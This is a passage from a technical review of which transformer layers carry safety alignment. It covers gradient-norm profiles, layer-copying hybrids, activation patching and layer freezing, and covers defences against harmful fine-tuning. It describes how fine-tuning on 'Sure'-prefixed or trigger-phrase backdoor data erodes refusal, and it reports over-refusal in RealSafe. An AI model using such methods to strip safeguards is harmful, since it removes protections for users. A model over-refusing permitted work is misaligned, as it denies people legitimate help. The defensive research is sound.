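Suppose an early layer has a gradient of length 2 and adds a vector of length 5, while a late layer has a gradient of length 0.5 and adds a vector of length 40. If the angle between the gradient and the added vector is the same in both layers, removing the late layer has twice the estimated effect, since 0.5 × 40 is 20 and 2 × 5 is 10. A ranking by gradient norm would put the early layer first by a factor of four. Targeted Vaccine could calculate gₗ₊₁·uₗ with almost no extra computation, because the forward pass already produces uₗ.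 The result would still be only a first-order estimate, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a layer.

### Why late gradients can be small on any data

The effect of depth follows from how gradients travel back through the layers. Let Jₗ be the matrix of derivatives of uₗ with respect to hₗ. Backpropagation then gives

gₗ = gₗ₊₁ + Jₗᵀgₗ₊₁

The first term comes straight back along the residual stream, and the second passes through the layer. The squared norm is

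‖gₗ‖² = ‖gₗ₊₁‖² + 2gₗ₊₁·(Jₗᵀgₗ₊₁) + ‖Jₗᵀgₗ₊₁‖²

The last term is never negative. The middle term can have either sign, but if it averages to zero, the gradient doesn't shrink on average as it passes back toward the input. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) derives this result for networks with random weights. On average, gradients on the hidden embeddings are at least as large in lower layers as in higher ones, regardless of what the text is about.

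Normalisation strengthens the effect. Most current language models use a design called Pre-LN, in which the attention part and the feed-forward part each rescale their input to a standard length before using it. The residual stream itself keeps its length until a final normalisation just before the prediction. In the simplest version, and leaving out some learned scaling factors and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, normalising a vector h with d entries gives

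N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

Doubling h doesn't change N(h). If h is the final hidden embedding, the model's prediction depends only on N(h), so L(2h) = L(h). Differentiating both sides with respect to h gives

2∇L(2h) = ∇L(h), so ∇L(2h) = ½∇L(h)

When the final vector h doubles in length, the gradient halves, although the prediction and the loss stay the same. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general bound of this kind, in which the derivatives of layer normalisation shrink in proportion to 1/‖h‖.

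This halving is exact only for the final vector. If an earlier vector doubles, the next layer normalises its input and adds the same vector as before, so the sum doesn't double. For example, suppose the last layer receives (3, 4) and adds (1, 0), giving (4, 4). If it receives (6, 8), it still adds (1, 0), and the result is (7, 8), which points in a different direction from (4, 4) and gives a different prediction. The gradient may then shrink by more or less than half.

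Hidden embeddings tend to get longer with depth. Xiong and colleagues show that in a Pre-LN model with random weights, the expected squared length after l layers lies between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d. At the midpoint of that range, the vector is about four times as long after layer 32 as after layer 1. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also finds that the variance of the residual stream grows linearly with depth while each block's output stays about the same size, so later blocks change the total proportionally less.

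A simplified model shows what these effects do together. Let the vector that enters layer l have length √l, as if every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest. Normalising the input divides a layer's derivatives by the length of that input, so let the part of the gradient that passes through the layer have length ‖gₗ₊₁‖/√l, again at right angles. Then

‖gₗ‖² = ‖gₗ₊₁‖² · (1 + 1/l)

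and the gradient norm at layer l is proportional to 1/√l. With 32 layers, the last ten have on average about half the norm of the first twenty. This is the same general pattern that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, and the calculation involves no harmful data, no safety training and no training at all. A real model won't follow it closely, since its layers add vectors of different lengths that partly line up. Still, it means that small late gradients need no explanation in terms of safety.

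In this simplified model, the length of the hidden embedding times the length of its gradient is the same at every layer. A shift of fixed length has less effect in a late layer, but a shift of 1% of the embedding's length has the same effect at every layer. Late layers therefore look insensitive only when the shift is a fixed length, not when it is proportional to the embedding's length.

Researchers could cancel much of the effect of depth by dividing each layer's gradient norm on harmful data by its norm on harmless data. Suppose the norms on harmful data in a four-layer model are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the norms on harmless data are also 4, 3, 2 and 1, every ratio is 1 and the norms on harmful data contain no information about safety. If the norms on harmless data are instead 8, 3, 2 and 0.5, the ratios are 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, and the last layer responds most strongly to harmful data relative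 to harmless data. Harmful answers may produce larger gradients overall in a model that refuses, but this only multiplies every ratio by the same factor.

### What researchers have measured

Published measurements mostly show that a model's architecture affects how gradient norms vary across its layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) compares two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that differ only in where they normalise. One uses Pre-LN, and the other uses Post-LN, the original Transformer design, which normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. At the beginning of training, before either model had learned anything about harmful requests, weight gradients were smaller in the later layers of the Pre-LN model but larger in the later layers of the Post-LN model. *NormFormer* (2021) also finds larger gradients in the early layers of Pre-LN models, and reduces the difference between layers by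 adding three normalisation operations to each one.

Xiong and colleagues found a slightly different pattern in a small Pre-LN translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. At the start of training, its weight gradients were almost the same size in every layer, whereas those in the Post-LN version grew towards the output. Six layers may be too few for a clear decline to appear, but the result is also a reason not to assume that every Pre-LN model has the same profile.

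*Mix-LN* also measured how much performance fell when layers were removed, and the results offer some support for using gradients to judge importance. In the Post-LN model, the late layers had large gradients and were critical. In the Pre-LN model, the late layers had small gradients, and removing one did little damage. But removing an earlier layer of the Pre-LN model usually did little damage too, except for the first, even though these layers had larger gradients. A larger gradient therefore didn't reliably identify an indispensable layer in this model.

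Researchers call the weakness of late layers in Pre-LN models the curse of depth. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) attributes this weakness to hidden embeddings growing so much that a deep layer's derivatives approach those of a layer that passes its input through unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the underlying proof, which assumes that inputs and parameters are independent and normally distributed, and that variance grows exponentially with depth, much faster than the linear growth Xiong and colleagues derive for untrained models.

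The layer may still matter even if the derivatives approach those of an unchanged input. A layer that adds a fixed vector v to every input has Jₗ = 0, so the gradient passes through it unchanged. Deleting the layer removes v from the residual stream, and if v pushes the model towards refusal, the model may start to comply.

LayerNorm Scaling, a proposed fix for the curse of depth, reduces the growth in variance and should therefore make late layers more useful. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement over the standard design on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Growth in the residual stream may explain why late gradients are small without fully explaining why late layers contribute little.

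In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared their hidden embeddings before and after. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, the change increased towards the output. If small gradients meant small changes, the change in a Pre-LN model should decrease towards the output, because its gradients are smaller in later layers. One reason it doesn't is that the residual stream accumulates changes, so a change at layer 3 is usually still visible at layer 12.

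Billa suspected that later layers also receive larger updates, and tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their norm per step. The table shows how steeply the change in hidden embeddings rose with depth in models trained to predict the next token, with zero meaning no overall rise.

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
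| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The rise disappeared in Pythia-160m and became steeper in the first two models. In a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the rise was 0.265 with equal updates, so the result varied with size even within one model family. Ordinary training in these runs also used lower learning rates for earlier layers, which probably explains some of the difference between the two columns, although the rise also appeared in runs with a uniform rate. Billa used Wikipedia text and included no safety training or instruction tuning, so the results may not carry over to harmful fine-tuning. They do show that update size explains where a model changes for some models and training objectives but not others.

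The best layer to fine-tune also depends on how the new data differ from the old, a finding Billa cites from *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2023). If the same is true of safety, defenders can't rely on a single list of important layers for every kind of attack.

### How training changes the harmful gradient

The clearest measurements of how training changes harmful gradients come from *Antibody*, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, which deliberately makes these gradients small. During safety training, it penalises the difference between the current harmful loss and the lowest harmful loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. By the first-order formula above, a step of length ρ can lower the loss by about ρ‖g‖, so for small ρ the penalty is approximately

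L_harm(w) − min L_harm(w + δ) ≈ ρ‖g_harm‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The penalty is therefore close to a penalty on the harmful gradient norm. Nguyen and colleagues checked that it worked by measuring the gradient norm of individual examples just before customer fine-tuning. After ordinary safety training, harmful examples had larger gradients than harmless ones. After training with the penalty, the harmful gradients were much smaller than before, and also smaller than the harmless ones.

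Adding only this penalty reduced the harmful score from 23.94% with ordinary safety training to 13.02%, measured after fine-tuning on school maths problems with 20% harmful data. So in these experiments a small gradient on harmful data was a sign of better protection, whereas Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a layer has nothing to do with safety.

The two interpretations don't strictly contradict each other, because Nguyen and colleagues compared whole models, while Liu and colleagues compared layers within one model. If the penalty shrinks the gradient equally in every layer, Targeted Vaccine's probabilities stay the same. The *Antibody* measurements aren't broken down by layer, so they don't show whether the ranking changes. They do show that a small norm can't be treated as a permanent property of the weights. A norm can be small because a layer barely affects the harmful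 answer, because safety training has flattened the loss around the current weights, or because the model already complies and has little left to learn from the example.

Small gradients on harmful data don't guarantee lasting protection, because a gradient measures only how the loss changes near the current weights. Nguyen and colleagues point out that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates. They therefore add a second defence during fine-tuning, which gives less weight to examples that look harmful.

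### The case for the norm as a cheap heuristic

For a defender, the effect of deleting a layer may not be the most relevant quantity. An attacker who fine-tunes a model doesn't delete anything, but takes many small steps that lower the harmful loss, and gradients describe exactly such steps. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, one step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by about

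η‖G₁‖² + η‖G₂‖² + … + η‖G_L‖²

where Gₗ is the gradient on all the weights of layer l and L is here the number of layers. If three layers have weight-gradient norms of 3, 2 and 1, they account for 64%, 29% and 7% of the drop. A defender who wants to know where the next step of an attack will do most of its work could reasonably start with these numbers.

Two details weaken the argument in practice. Most of these attacks use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the update for each weight separately, so a layer with small gradients can still change a lot. And Targeted Vaccine measures gradients on hidden embeddings, to which the formula doesn't apply.

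A separate argument supports the hidden-embedding norm, which measures how much a shift of a given length in one layer's embeddings could lower the harmful loss. Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine guard against such shifts. If fine-tuning shifted every layer's embeddings by the same length, the shifts would be most dangerous at the layers with the largest norms. Billa's results suggest that the shifts are usually larger near the output, at least relative to the size of the embeddings. A defender could correct for this by multiplying each layer's gradient norm by the length of the shift measured there in a trial attack.

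The norm's main advantage is that it takes little compute to measure. One forward and backward pass gives the norm at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, while testing the removal of each layer takes 32 evaluations, and testing each layer as the target of a defence takes 32 rounds of safety training. Misjudging a layer also does little harm in Targeted Vaccine, which recalculates the norms during training and never excludes a layer completely. With one more pass on harmless examples at each measurement, the algorithm could sample layers by the ratio of the two norms, which would remove much of the effect of depth.

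## Copying safety-trained layers into a model without safety training

A more direct way to test what layers do is to copy them from a model that refuses harmful requests into a model of the same design that complies with them, then count how often the hybrid refuses. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) ran a detailed test of this kind in *Localizing Safety Alignment*.

Copying layers shows which weights transfer refusal to another model. It can't show which layers resist later fine-tuning, because the hybrids aren't trained further. Finding which layers the safety-trained model needs for refusal would require the reverse swap, putting layers without safety training into that model, which Zong and colleagues didn't try.

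### Two pairs of models

Each of the two pairs consists of an aligned model and a base model, meaning here the one without the extra safety training. Each model has 7 to 8 billion parameters.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, for one epoch on about 15,000 harmful prompts with refusals to produce RealSafe-R1-7B. The RealSafe pair is well matched because every difference between the two models' weights comes from this training.

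In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the DeepSeek model already fully refused 35.5% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 98.0% for RealSafe. But RealSafe also refused 88.8% of the safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones, while the DeepSeek model refused 8.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RealSafe refuses too often because its training data lacked harmless examples. RealSafe's layers may therefore carry something closer to a general readiness to refuse than an ability to recognise harm.

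The Llama pair is not well matched. Zong and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, but they describe the aligned model, saferlhf_ultra_sft, as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant. The hosting company Featherless also lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting point on its page for the model, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025). The two models therefore differ by Meta's instruction tuning, which includes safety training, and by the later fine-tuning, so copying a layer transfers the effects of both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have been a better base model, although it already refuses so many harmful requests that few useful test prompts might remain.

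### Building and testing the hybrids

Zong and colleagues build hybrids by replacing chosen weight matrices in the base model with the matching ones from the aligned model. In some hybrids, they replace all the attention and feed-forward weights in a block of consecutive layers, which is either the first, middle or last five layers or one half of the model. In others, they replace only the attention weights, or only the feed-forward weights, in every layer.

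The harmful prompts come from three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. For each pair of models, the team kept up to 30 prompts per benchmark that the aligned model refused and the base model answered. The base model therefore starts at 0 out of 30 and the aligned model at 30, so a hybrid's count shows roughly how much of the gap the copied weights close. For the RealSafe pair, the team later repeated the main tests on 100 newly written prompts, chosen by the same rule. Because the two models disagree on every chosen prompt, the counts would not show any damage to refusals that the base model already gave.

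The researchers read all the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it explicitly rejected the request as harmful or unethical, so an evasive answer with no dangerous content didn't count. Reading by hand avoids the mistakes of an automatic classifier, but they don't report how often different readers agreed.

### What the last layers restore

The table shows the number of refusals for each hybrid. Cells with three numbers give the refusals on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, out of 30 prompts each.

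| Copied weights | RealSafe pair | RealSafe pair, 100 prompts | Llama pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 8 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |

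In the RealSafe pair, copying the last five layers restores 13 of 90 refusals on the three benchmarks, and copying the first five restores 6. On the 100 prompts, the two do equally well. Liu and colleagues inferred from gradient norms in Llama-2-7B that the last layers have less to do with refusal than the first. If that were true here, copying the last five should do worse than copying the first five, but it doesn't. However, Zong and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so these models may have a different gradient profile.

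The four identical counts of 8 may come mostly from random sampling rather than from the copied layers. The team sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model can answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. The 100 prompts were selected because the DeepSeek model had answered each of them once. If it refuses each candidate prompt 8% of the time, it would still refuse about 8 of the selected prompts on a second run. The results include no second run of the unmodified base model, so it isn't clear that copying any group of five layers restores refusals on this set.

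Copying half of the layers at a time gives a clearer result. The second half restores 44 refusals and the first half restores 24. If we treat the two samples as independent, this gap is about three times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. Late layers as a group therefore transfer more refusal than early ones in this pair. No hybrid received exactly the last ten layers, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 44 refusals depend on them.

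The result is reversed in the Llama pair, where copying the first half of the layers restores 30 of 90 refusals and copying the second half restores 2. Copying the last five layers restores none, which fits the claim that they contribute little. But copying the middle five also restores none, and copying the first five restores only one. Five layers seem too few to make this model refuse, regardless of their position.

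### Blocks of four layers

Feed-forward weights transfer far more refusal than attention weights. This may be partly because the feed-forward networks of Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many weights as its attention parts. Feed-forward weights also transfer over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered, the hybrid with all of RealSafe's feed-forward weights refused 33, while the hybrid with the second half of RealSafe's layers refused 7.

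To find which layers' feed-forward networks produce the effect, Zong and colleagues divided the networks into blocks of four layers, which gave seven blocks in the RealSafe pair and eight in the Llama pair. They then ran a greedy search on each benchmark. The search starts with the block that restores the most refusals by itself, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining block gives the highest count until it has copied them all. With seven blocks, this requires testing 28 hybrids, compared with 127 for every combination.

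All six searches chose layers 8–11 first, counting from 0. The paper calls these layers "mid-network", although they lie in the first half of the model in both pairs. The next table compares these layers, copied alone, with the best of the other blocks and the last block.

| Pair and prompts | Layers 8–11 | Best other block | Last block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt (30) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
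| RealSafe, SGXSTest (30) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench (30) | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| RealSafe, larger set (100) | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt (30) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench (30) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Layers 8–11 rank first in all six comparisons, but never by more than one refusal on the 30-prompt sets. On SGXSTest they tie with four other blocks in the RealSafe pair and with all seven others in the Llama pair, where every block scores zero. They rank first there only because the tie-break favours the hybrid with more answers that are safe without being refusals.

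Another experiment in the paper shows how much such counts vary by chance. Zong and colleagues tested the three greedy orders for the RealSafe pair on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The three final hybrids are the same model, since the order doesn't matter once all seven blocks have been copied, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts.

On the larger set, layers 8–11 restore 13 refusals and the last block 7. If the samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

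√(0.13·0.87/100 + 0.07·0.93/100) ≈ 0.042

so the gap of 0.06 is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Adding the three smaller benchmarks gives 33 of 190 refusals for layers 8–11 and 16 of 190 for the last block, or about 2.6 standard errors. That overstates the evidence a little, because the team singled out layers 8–11 after seeing the smaller benchmarks. Still, these layers probably do carry more transferable refusal than the last four in the RealSafe pair. They don't carry most of it, since the second half of the model, which doesn't include them, restores 44 refusals on the larger set.

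### Why the effects of layers don't add up

As the greedy search on the 100 prompts adds blocks, the number of refusals rises from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then falls to 61 when the final block, layers 0–3, is added. The count also falls at least once in five of the six searches on the smaller benchmarks.

A copied layer can reduce refusals because it learned to work with other safety-trained layers, and some of those may be missing from the hybrid. Suppose that in the earlier toy model, where the refusal score starts at −1 and must end above zero for a refusal, safety training has instead changed three layers:

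- Layer A adds 2 to the score whenever a request mentions a dangerous topic.
- Layer C sets a flag if the request is actually harmful.
- Layer B, which comes after C, adds 2 if the flag is set and subtracts 2 if it isn't.

With all three layers, a harmful request scores 3 and the model refuses, while a harmless question about a dangerous topic scores −1 and the model answers. If we copy only A into a base model, a harmful request scores 1 and the hybrid refuses. Adding B lowers the score to −1, because nothing sets the flag, and the hybrid complies. But if the hybrid starts with C, which has no effect by itself, adding B raises the score from −1 to 1 and the hybrid refuses. Because B's effect depends on which other layers have been copied, no single ranking of the three layers can place B correctly.

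Zong and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it's unknown whether their hybrids work like this. The drop from 64 to 61 is weak evidence by itself because it is less than half a standard error. The search also picked the 64 as the better of two noisy counts, and picking this way tends to overstate the count. The largest drop in the study, from 24 to 19 of 30 on TwinPrompt, is only about 1.5 standard errors.

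There is much better evidence that blocks reinforce each other. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks separately restores a total of one refusal on AdvBench, while copying them together restores 17. On TwinPrompt, the figures are 3 and 21. Layers 20–23 restore no refusals on any of the three benchmarks when copied alone, but refusals rise from 12 to 21 when the TwinPrompt search adds them last. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers seventh coincides with a drop from 8 to 4. Copying only layers 20–23 would therefore have made them seem irrelevant, and the zero for the last five layers of the same model is no more reliable as evidence that those layers don't matter.

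Removing layers has a similar weakness when several layers perform the same function. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a forum post about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reports that no single layer was necessary for refusal.

The last block's place in the greedy order varies with the benchmark:

| Pair and prompts | Place of the last block | Refusals before and after adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
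| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 6th of 7 | 21 → 24 of 30 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3rd of 7 | 6 → 9 of 30 |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 6th of 7 | 25 → 24 of 30 |
| RealSafe, larger set | 4th of 7 | 42 → 52 of 100 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 6th of 8 | 11 → 10 of 30 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 8th of 8 | 4 → 4 of 30 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 7th of 8 | 12 → 12 of 30 |

In the Llama pair, the last block always comes late in the order and never adds a refusal. This supports the claim about the last layers better than the zero for copying the last five layers alone, because here the block joins a hybrid that already refuses some requests. In the RealSafe pair, the last block comes anywhere from third to sixth and usually helps. Some of this variation must be noise, since a difference of one or two refusals can change the order. A block can also come late because it duplicates something already copied, rather than because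 it does nothing.

### Copying activations instead of weights

Other researchers copy activations instead of weights. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) replaced the hidden embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B with those of its instruct version, one layer at a time. He used 80 pairs of answers, ranked by human annotators for helpfulness or harmlessness, to measure how much each replacement favoured the better answer. The middle layers had a large effect, while early and late layers had little.

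The small effect of copying late hidden embeddings is hard to interpret. The hidden embedding after the last layer contains almost everything that determines the next token, so copying it for every token should make the base model predict nearly what the instruct model predicts. If copying it changes little, the two models may barely differ on these pairs, in which case the result isn't evidence about the weights of the late layers. The experiment also measured preference between two given answers, not refusal.

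Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, copied the activations of individual neurons, the intermediate values inside a feed-forward network. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and ranked the neurons by how much this training changed their activations. At each new token, they ran the safety-trained model, stored the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, and inserted them into the model from before safety training. Copying the activations of these neurons, which make up 2.9% to 5.7% of each model's neurons, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score.

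Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect. So the layers the neurons came from can't explain the result, and a method that selects whole layers may be too coarse to find the neurons that matter for safety.

The highest-ranked neurons in Llama-2-7B are also in surprisingly late layers. At least eight of the ten that Chen and colleagues list are in layers 26–30, within the region that Liu and colleagues called safety-irrelevant in the same model. This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because the ranking reflects how much a neuron's activation changed, and nobody tested the late neurons separately. Copied activations also include the effects of earlier layers. In the toy model, copying layer B's activations from the aligned model would transfer the effect of C's flag, even into a base model that has no C, but copying only B's weights would not. Late layers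 can therefore look important when researchers copy activations and unimportant when they copy weights.

### Merging layers to repair a model

A defence can also copy layers, to restore safety after fine-tuning has damaged it. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) train a separate set of LoRA adapters on safe answers and blend them into a customer's fine-tuned model, but only where the fine-tuning has moved the weights in an unsafe direction. To find that direction for each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from those of the instruct model:

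V = W_aligned − W_base

They then project the customer's update ΔW onto this difference and compute the cosine similarity between the update and its projection:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the update with a weighted average of the customer's adapter and the safe one. As with the Llama pair, the problem is that V includes everything instruction tuning changed, not just safety.

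Djuhera and colleagues compared this rule with one that picks layers by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the change. They used models fine-tuned on school maths problems and measured the percentage of harmful answers and the percentage of maths problems answered correctly.

| Model | Rule for choosing layers | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No repair | 28.30 | 78.24 |
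| | Size of the change | 17.40 | 42.10 |
| | Direction of the change | 8.80 | 78.50 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | No repair | 25.30 | 70.13 |
| | Size of the change | 15.80 | 45.30 |
| | Direction of the change | 8.20 | 72.90 |

Selecting layers by direction was better on both measures in both models. Size alone can't distinguish a large change that helps with maths from a change that weakens refusal. The harmful gradient norm also ignores direction, so it has the same limitation. But Djuhera and colleagues compared weight changes after ordinary fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show whether selecting by direction would also identify better layers to protect before an attack.

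## Scaling, pruning and freezing layers

Copying weights shows which layers can transfer refusal, but not which ones a safety-trained model relies on. To find those, researchers strengthen, weaken or delete some of the model's layers, or freeze them while the rest of the model trains, and then count refusals. Four such studies reached different conclusions about where the important layers are, partly because several of them did not test every layer.

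### How Safety Layers finds its range

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues argue that a short run of middle layers recognises harmful requests. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They studied four safety-trained models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-3-mini, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma-2B, which has 18.

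The method starts with the hidden embedding of each prompt's last token. All the prompts use the same template, which ends in a colon, so this vector is the same for every prompt when it enters the first layer, and any later difference comes from what the layers add to it. The team drew 500 random pairs of harmless questions and 500 pairs of one harmless and one harmful question, and measured the angle between the two vectors at every layer. If, for example, the harmless pairs are 30° apart on average and the mixed pairs 50°, the gap between the two averages is 20°.

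In all four models, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened in the middle and then levelled off. The base versions of three of the models showed no noticeable gap at any layer, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, has no public base version. The layers where the gap widens are a first estimate of the safety layers. Later layers may still contribute to safety, because they can turn an existing difference into a refusal without widening the angle.

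To refine the estimate, Li and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a range of consecutive layers by a factor α and counted over-refusals on 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as how to kill time. Harmful questions would have been a more direct test, but the model was willing to answer too few of them to separate one range from another. Llama-3 was willing to answer 29 harmful questions before scaling and 9 after, whether the team scaled layers 6–12 or layers 7–12 by 1.2.

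The search first moves the upper end of the range until over-refusals peak, then moves the lower end. These are the counts for Llama-2, which refused 169 of the 721 questions before scaling by 1.15. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Moving the upper end | Over-refusals | Moving the lower end | Over-refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 6–14 | 297 |
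| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The result is layers 6–14. The same procedure gives layers 6–12 in Llama-3, 6–11 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. In Phi-3-mini, the team ran the search twice, once scaling the layers down by a factor of 0.8 and once scaling them up by 1.2, and got the same range both times. This is good evidence that the range doesn't depend on the exact factor.

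The boundaries are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues reason that strengthening an irrelevant layer dilutes the influence of the safety layers, so over-refusals fall when the range grows too wide. But adding layer 5 to the strengthened range in Llama-2 removed 108 refusals, which is hard to explain if that layer has nothing to do with refusal. Layer 5 may prepare information that the next layers use, and strengthening it may spoil their input. The search finds the range that produces the most refusals when strengthened, and a layer outside that range can still affect refusal.

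The scaling experiment also provides no evidence about the last layers. No reported range goes beyond layer 17 in the 32-layer models or layer 13 in Gemma-2B, because the search only adjusts the first estimate by a few layers. In a separate test, the team copied layers 16–31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its base model. The hybrid wrote better answers but still didn't refuse.

### Freezing the chosen layers

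Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with the chosen layers frozen, a method they call Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning. They used three datasets without harmful requests. One contained 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, many of them about finance. Another contained 4,000 examples whose answers all began by agreeing to help, with words such as "Sure, the answer is". The third, the backdoor data, mixed 1,500 ordinary examples with 1,500 whose questions contained a trigger phrase and whose answers began by agreeing to help. The harm rate is the percentage of 520 harmful questions that the model was willing to answer after fine-tuning.

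For comparison, the team also froze all the layers before the chosen range and, separately, all the layers after it. They did this only with the ordinary and "Sure" data, which the table covers. The last column therefore tests the last layers, but only as part of a larger group.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Chosen layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
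| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, ordinary | 5.77 | 44.42 | 9.62 | 59.42 | 37.31 |
| Llama-2, ordinary | 1.35 | 10.58 | 2.88 | 33.65 | 13.65 |
| Gemma-2B, ordinary | 3.27 | 18.27 | 5.58 | 19.42 | 19.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, ordinary | 0.77 | 40.00 | 7.12 | 34.04 | 35.12 |
| Llama-3, "Sure" | 5.77 | 42.69 | 6.15 | 65.77 | 33.65 |
| Llama-2, "Sure" | 1.35 | 58.85 | 6.73 | 70.96 | 50.58 |
| Gemma-2B, "Sure" | 3.27 | 54.04 | 6.35 | 57.88 | 44.42 |
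| Phi-3-mini, "Sure" | 0.77 | 87.69 | 3.27 | 65.58 | 58.65 |

Freezing the chosen layers kept the harm rate below 10% in every row. With the backdoor data, the rate was between 5.19% and 9.04%, compared with 48.08% to 80.96% when nothing was frozen. In Phi-3-mini, the frozen range covers only 5 of 32 layers. The models learned the customer's task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

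Gemma-2B gives the fairest comparison because each of the three groups contains six layers. With the "Sure" data, freezing the middle six layers left a harm rate of 6.35%, compared with 44.42% for the last six and 57.88% for the first six. The number of frozen layers can't explain that difference. In the other models, the later group is two to three times as large as the chosen group, or larger, but freezing it protects much less.

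These results partly support the claim about late layers. A defender who can freeze only one group should choose the middle layers, but freezing the later layers also lowered the harm rate in all four models with the "Sure" data, by 8 to 29 points. With the ordinary data, it lowered the rate in two models and raised it slightly in the other two. Freezing the early layers, which usually have the largest gradients in models of this design, raised the harm rate in three of the four models with both kinds of data, possibly because the remaining layers, including the middle ones, then have to change more to fit the data.

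The team also mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and compared freezing layers with Lisa, an existing defence that limits how far the model drifts during fine-tuning. The table gives the harm rates.

| Model and number of harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lisa | Chosen layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 50 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2, 100 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 |
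| Llama-2, 200 | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, 50 | 59.4 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, 100 | 90.7 | 61.3 | 23.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, 200 | 98.8 | 87.4 | 78.8 |

Freezing did better than Lisa throughout, but its protection weakened quickly as harmful examples were added. With 200 harmful examples, both models answered more than two thirds of the harmful questions even though the chosen layers hadn't changed. The published comparison with late layers didn't include these mixtures, so it doesn't show how well freezing the last layers would protect against fine-tuning on harmful data.

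### Scaling one layer at a time

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scaling test, but to help filter training data. Its method, LARF, looks for training examples that appear harmless but weaken refusal, so that a provider can remove them before fine-tuning. LARF first uses the scaling test to choose a single "safety-sensitive" layer, then compares hidden embeddings at that layer.

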